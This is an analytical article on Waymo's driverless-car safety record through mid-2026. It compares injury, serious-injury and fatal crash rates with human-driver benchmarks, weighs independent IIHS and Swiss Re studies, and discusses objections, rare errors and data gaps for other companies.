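In the same months that Waymo's cars were driving into closed freeway lanes, they had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates Waymo publishes imply about 182 crashes with a reported injury over that distance, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,023 that average human drivers would have had.

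| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag goes off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused, and injuries to anyone involved, not just people in the Waymo.

### How Waymo calculates the human rate

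Waymo bases its human crash rates on police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than freeways). Using local figures makes a large difference because human drivers have about 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, but only about 2 in Phoenix.

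Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive within each city. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8, but the fair human benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does 75 percent of its driving downtown is 5. The adjustment favors Waymo in this example, but leaving it out would compare mostly downtown driving with mostly suburban driving. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the human benchmark may be too low if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do.

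Another choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure makes human drivers look about 40 percent safer than they are.

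The most debatable step is the correction for unreported crashes. Robotaxi companies must report to NHTSA every crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers often don't call the police after a crash. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this raises the human rate by almost half. The estimate is national, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74 percent. The airbag figures are uncorrected and still show an 82 percent reduction, so the correction does not explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

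Chance now has little effect on the estimated reduction in injury crashes as a whole. With 182 crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 79 to 85 percent, although this ignores any error in the correction. The estimated reduction in serious injuries is less certain, with an interval of 85 to 99 percent, because it comes from only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected.

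The count of three may be too low. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms a serious or fatal injury, and it marks cases as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), by a Texas injury lawyer, lists four Waymo reports labeled as serious with hospitalization, plus one death, between June 2025 and July 2026 alone. Police may have rated some of those injuries as less serious, and some of the cars may have had a safety driver. If the true count were six, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

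The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarizes the first two. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues analyzed 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. A year later, they analyzed 56.7 million miles, enough to compare crash types. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 80 percent while the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

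### Which crashes became rarer

The reduction varies widely by crash type. This table gives Waymo's counts of injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles for the main types.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
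| Sideswipes and other lateral crashes | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The pedestrian and cyclist figures are strong evidence that the fleet's perception works in ordinary conditions, because a fleet that often failed to detect people on city streets could not have such a record.

Jang reached compatible results with a method that doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every company. Jang used a language model to sort companies' crash descriptions into types, then compared the mix with that of human crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. The method can show that driverless cars have a different mix of crashes, but not whether they crash less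 overall.

Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, the driverless car hit the other vehicle only about 12% as often as it was hit. Among human drivers, hitting and being hit are equally common.

This difference accounts for nearly all of the 48 percent reduction. Of the 169 rear-end crashes expected with human drivers, about 85 would be ones in which another driver hit their car from behind. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's 88 crashes, other drivers hit its cars from behind about 78 times. That is roughly as often as they hit human-driven cars, so needless braking by Waymo's cars does not seem to cause many extra injuries. The calculation is rough because Jang's ratio comes from earlier years and several companies.

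### Studies from outside Waymo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers started with the reports that several companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes with the automation engaged. They then kept the 22 percent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

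Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes included in the analysis, over about 50 million miles. They had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, though so far only "on a limited scale."

Results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. This is plausible, since Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there, and minor crashes are easier to leave unreported. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, but it had driven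 only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, which people file against the insurer of the vehicle they blame. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in the same zip codes and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a larger study over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The differences were 86 and 90 percent when the study compared Waymo only with newer human-driven cars, so newer safety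 equipment explains little of the gap.

Claims also measure responsibility more closely than crash counts do, because people do not usually claim against a driver they have hit from behind. However, claims can take years to settle, and Swiss Re's study was not independent of Waymo.

### Objections and how much they matter

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo. IIHS did its own analysis, but with Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Cruise's false report to NHTSA shows that a company can mislead regulators about a crash. Waymo publishes its mileage and the identification number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation and detect misreporting more easily. Hiding many injury crashes would also be difficult, because injured people, police officers and lawyers know about them.

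Waymo's accounts of who caused a crash deserve more caution. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes and reached the conclusion in its title, but companies write the crash descriptions such reviews use. From such descriptions, Jang's language model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the damage pattern showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. Waymo's main figures avoid this problem because they count crashes regardless of fault.

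Critics also object to the benchmark. Streetsblog calls the average human driver a "way too low" standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that its comparison is with the driving that happens now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both positions are reasonable. The average driver is the right benchmark for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, but a stricter one is needed to judge whether a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person. If careful drivers had half the average injury rate (an invented figure), Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs.

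Another problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. In Jang's data, about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. Among the more severe crashes, 14 percent of those with an empty driverless car caused an injury, compared with 44 percent of those with an occupied one and 66 percent for human-driven vehicles. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in severity.

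If Waymo's injury crashes would increase in the same proportion with someone always in the car, there would have been about 284 instead of 182, and the reduction would be 72 percent. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would lower it to about 59 percent, which is close to a worst case and still a large reduction. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent.

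The total also combines many versions of the software, so good results from older versions could hide a recent decline. The published figures suggest that this has not happened. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes over about 170 million miles through December 2025, and reports the same reduction over 271 million, so the reduction over the latest 100 million miles must have been about the same. Because that figure is an average across the versions in use, it cannot rule out a defect in one release that affects only one kind of scene, as happened with school buses in September 2025.

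### What the record shows about deaths

Human drivers in the United States have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, the RAND formula would establish with 95 percent confidence only that its death rate was under about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is barely below the human rate.

Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes by the end of June 2026, and in a third that August. None of the available evidence establishes that a Waymo caused a death.

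The first was in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it. According to Waymo, an SUV then hit the cars from behind at high speed. The six-car pileup killed one person and injured five others.

The second was in Tempe at 1:21 a.m. on September 14, 2025. A Waymo was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian on the sidewalk when a motorcycle hit its left rear corner, according to the company's report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The Waymo was traveling at 8 mph. Seconds later, the driver of a Chevrolet Camaro hit the 18-year-old motorcyclist and fled, according to Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025).

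The third crash, in Dallas on August 7, 2026, began much like the Cruise crash of 2023. A man was crossing the street outside a crosswalk when an SUV hit him and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo coming the other way. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, gives Waymo's account. The car was traveling at about 24 mph when it detected the man 150 feet ahead, and it began to slow in case he entered its lane. It had slowed to about 5 mph when he hit its left rear side, and it then stopped and stayed where it was. The man died in the hospital.

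If this account is accurate, the Waymo did what Koopman thought the Cruise car should have done. It slowed for a person in another lane before anything had gone wrong, and it did not move after the collision. One crash cannot show how reliably Waymo's cars do this.

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are fewer than the three deaths expected from human drivers, but the difference could easily be chance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 37 percent of the time. With 95 percent confidence, the record shows only that Waymo's rate is below about 2.3 per 100 million miles, and that limit is nearly twice the human rate.

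The comparison is also imprecise. The human figure is a national average that includes rural highways, where Waymo does not drive. It also counts deaths, while Waymo's record counts fatal crashes involving its cars, and a single death may involve two human-driven vehicles. Excluding crashes that other drivers caused might reduce Waymo's count to zero, but a fair comparison would have to exclude them from the human figure too.

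After three fatal crashes, Waymo's cars would need about 650 million miles in total to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is below 1.2. At Waymo's reported pace of about 4 million miles a week, they would reach that total in the spring of 2028 if there were no more fatal crashes. They would reach it sooner if the fleet grew, but another death would raise the number of miles needed. Someone may already have died after a crash in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, when a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* (2026) reports that one person had life-threatening injuries.

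Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to measure deaths separately, so it counts them with serious injuries. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely. The reduction would be misleading only if the software had some rare failure that tended to kill people rather than injure them, such as failing to detect a pedestrian while driving at high speed.

Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations show how the software handles situations that kill people today, but they cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only automated cars would cause.

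### Errors that do not end in a crash

Cars can have a low crash rate and still make serious errors in rare scenes, because those scenes add very few crashes to the total. Suppose, using invented rates, that Waymo's cars meet a certain kind of scene once every million miles and respond wrongly every time, and that one error in 50 causes an injury crash. Over 271 million miles, they would make 271 errors and cause about five injury crashes. Without those five crashes, the overall reduction would rise by only half a percentage point, to just under 83 percent.

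The crash record would not include the other 266 errors. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus while its stop arms were out, after a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car. NTSB investigators found that six vehicles in total passed the bus, and there was no crash. In May 2026, a Waymo in Dallas drove through a red light, and other drivers avoided it. The company said the signal had looked "heavily dimmed" from the car's lane, according to Dallas Express. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that such delays rarely appear in the data that Waymo must report.

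These omissions do not make the crash comparison unfair, because the human figures also exclude near misses and illegal maneuvers. Human drivers run red lights too, and several other vehicles passed the bus in Austin. But nobody has a human rate for most of these errors, so it is hard to say whether Waymo's cars make them more or less often than human drivers do.

Waymo's analysis also leaves out crashes that involved no contact with its car, to match how vehicles are counted in police data. If a driver swerved around a robotaxi stopped in the road and then hit another car, the analysis would not include the crash.

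Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars failed to handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. This is right about situations that occur regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because the fleet encounters them often enough for failures to affect the rate. The argument is much weaker for rarer situations, such as a closed freeway ramp or a flooded road.

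### New cities, weather and freeways

Waymo's injury crash record in one city seems to be a fairly good guide to its record in another, as long as the cities are similar. Its rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Human drivers' rates vary much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the percentage reduction depends heavily on how often people crash in each city. The reduction is 65 percent in Los Angeles and 90 percent in San Francisco, even though Waymo's rates in the two cities are close.

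Researchers can also check the injury figures fairly quickly in a new city. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 and had about 7 injury crashes, compared with about 56 expected from human drivers. Chance cannot explain a difference that large. However, at the national rate for human drivers, the expected number of deaths over that distance is only about 0.1, so the Atlanta data provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

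Safety in snow is harder to judge because none of the five cities gets much of it, and neither Waymo's figures nor the human ones include a meaningful amount of driving in it. Snow can hide lane markings, cover sensors and change a car's stopping distance. The 271 million miles show that the basic system works well, which is a reason to expect good results in snow, but they did not test it there. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars have driven only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

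The comparison with human drivers does not cover freeways. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate comparison. The 82 percent figure therefore does not conflict with California's decision to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### Other companies' cars

Nearly all that is known about the crash rate of driverless cars concerns Waymo's cars. Waymo accounted for 455 of the 456 driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of "driverless".

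Waymo's safety record should not count in favor of other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that companies had reported to California to calculate crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than Uber's human drivers, while Cruise's crashed more often. The samples were small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. But both companies operated in the same city at about the same time, so differences in roads and weather are unlikely to explain the gap.

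Tesla, which also runs robotaxis in Austin, has not published enough data for a comparison. IIHS said in July 2026 that only Waymo had volunteered its driverless mileage. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for Tesla without knowing how many miles its cars drove and which of those miles had a human supervisor. Audacy reported in the spring of 2026 that Tesla had also removed the descriptions of its Austin crashes from public filings. IIHS used such descriptions to decide which minor incidents a person would have reported to the police, so outsiders could not repeat that step for Tesla even with its mileage.
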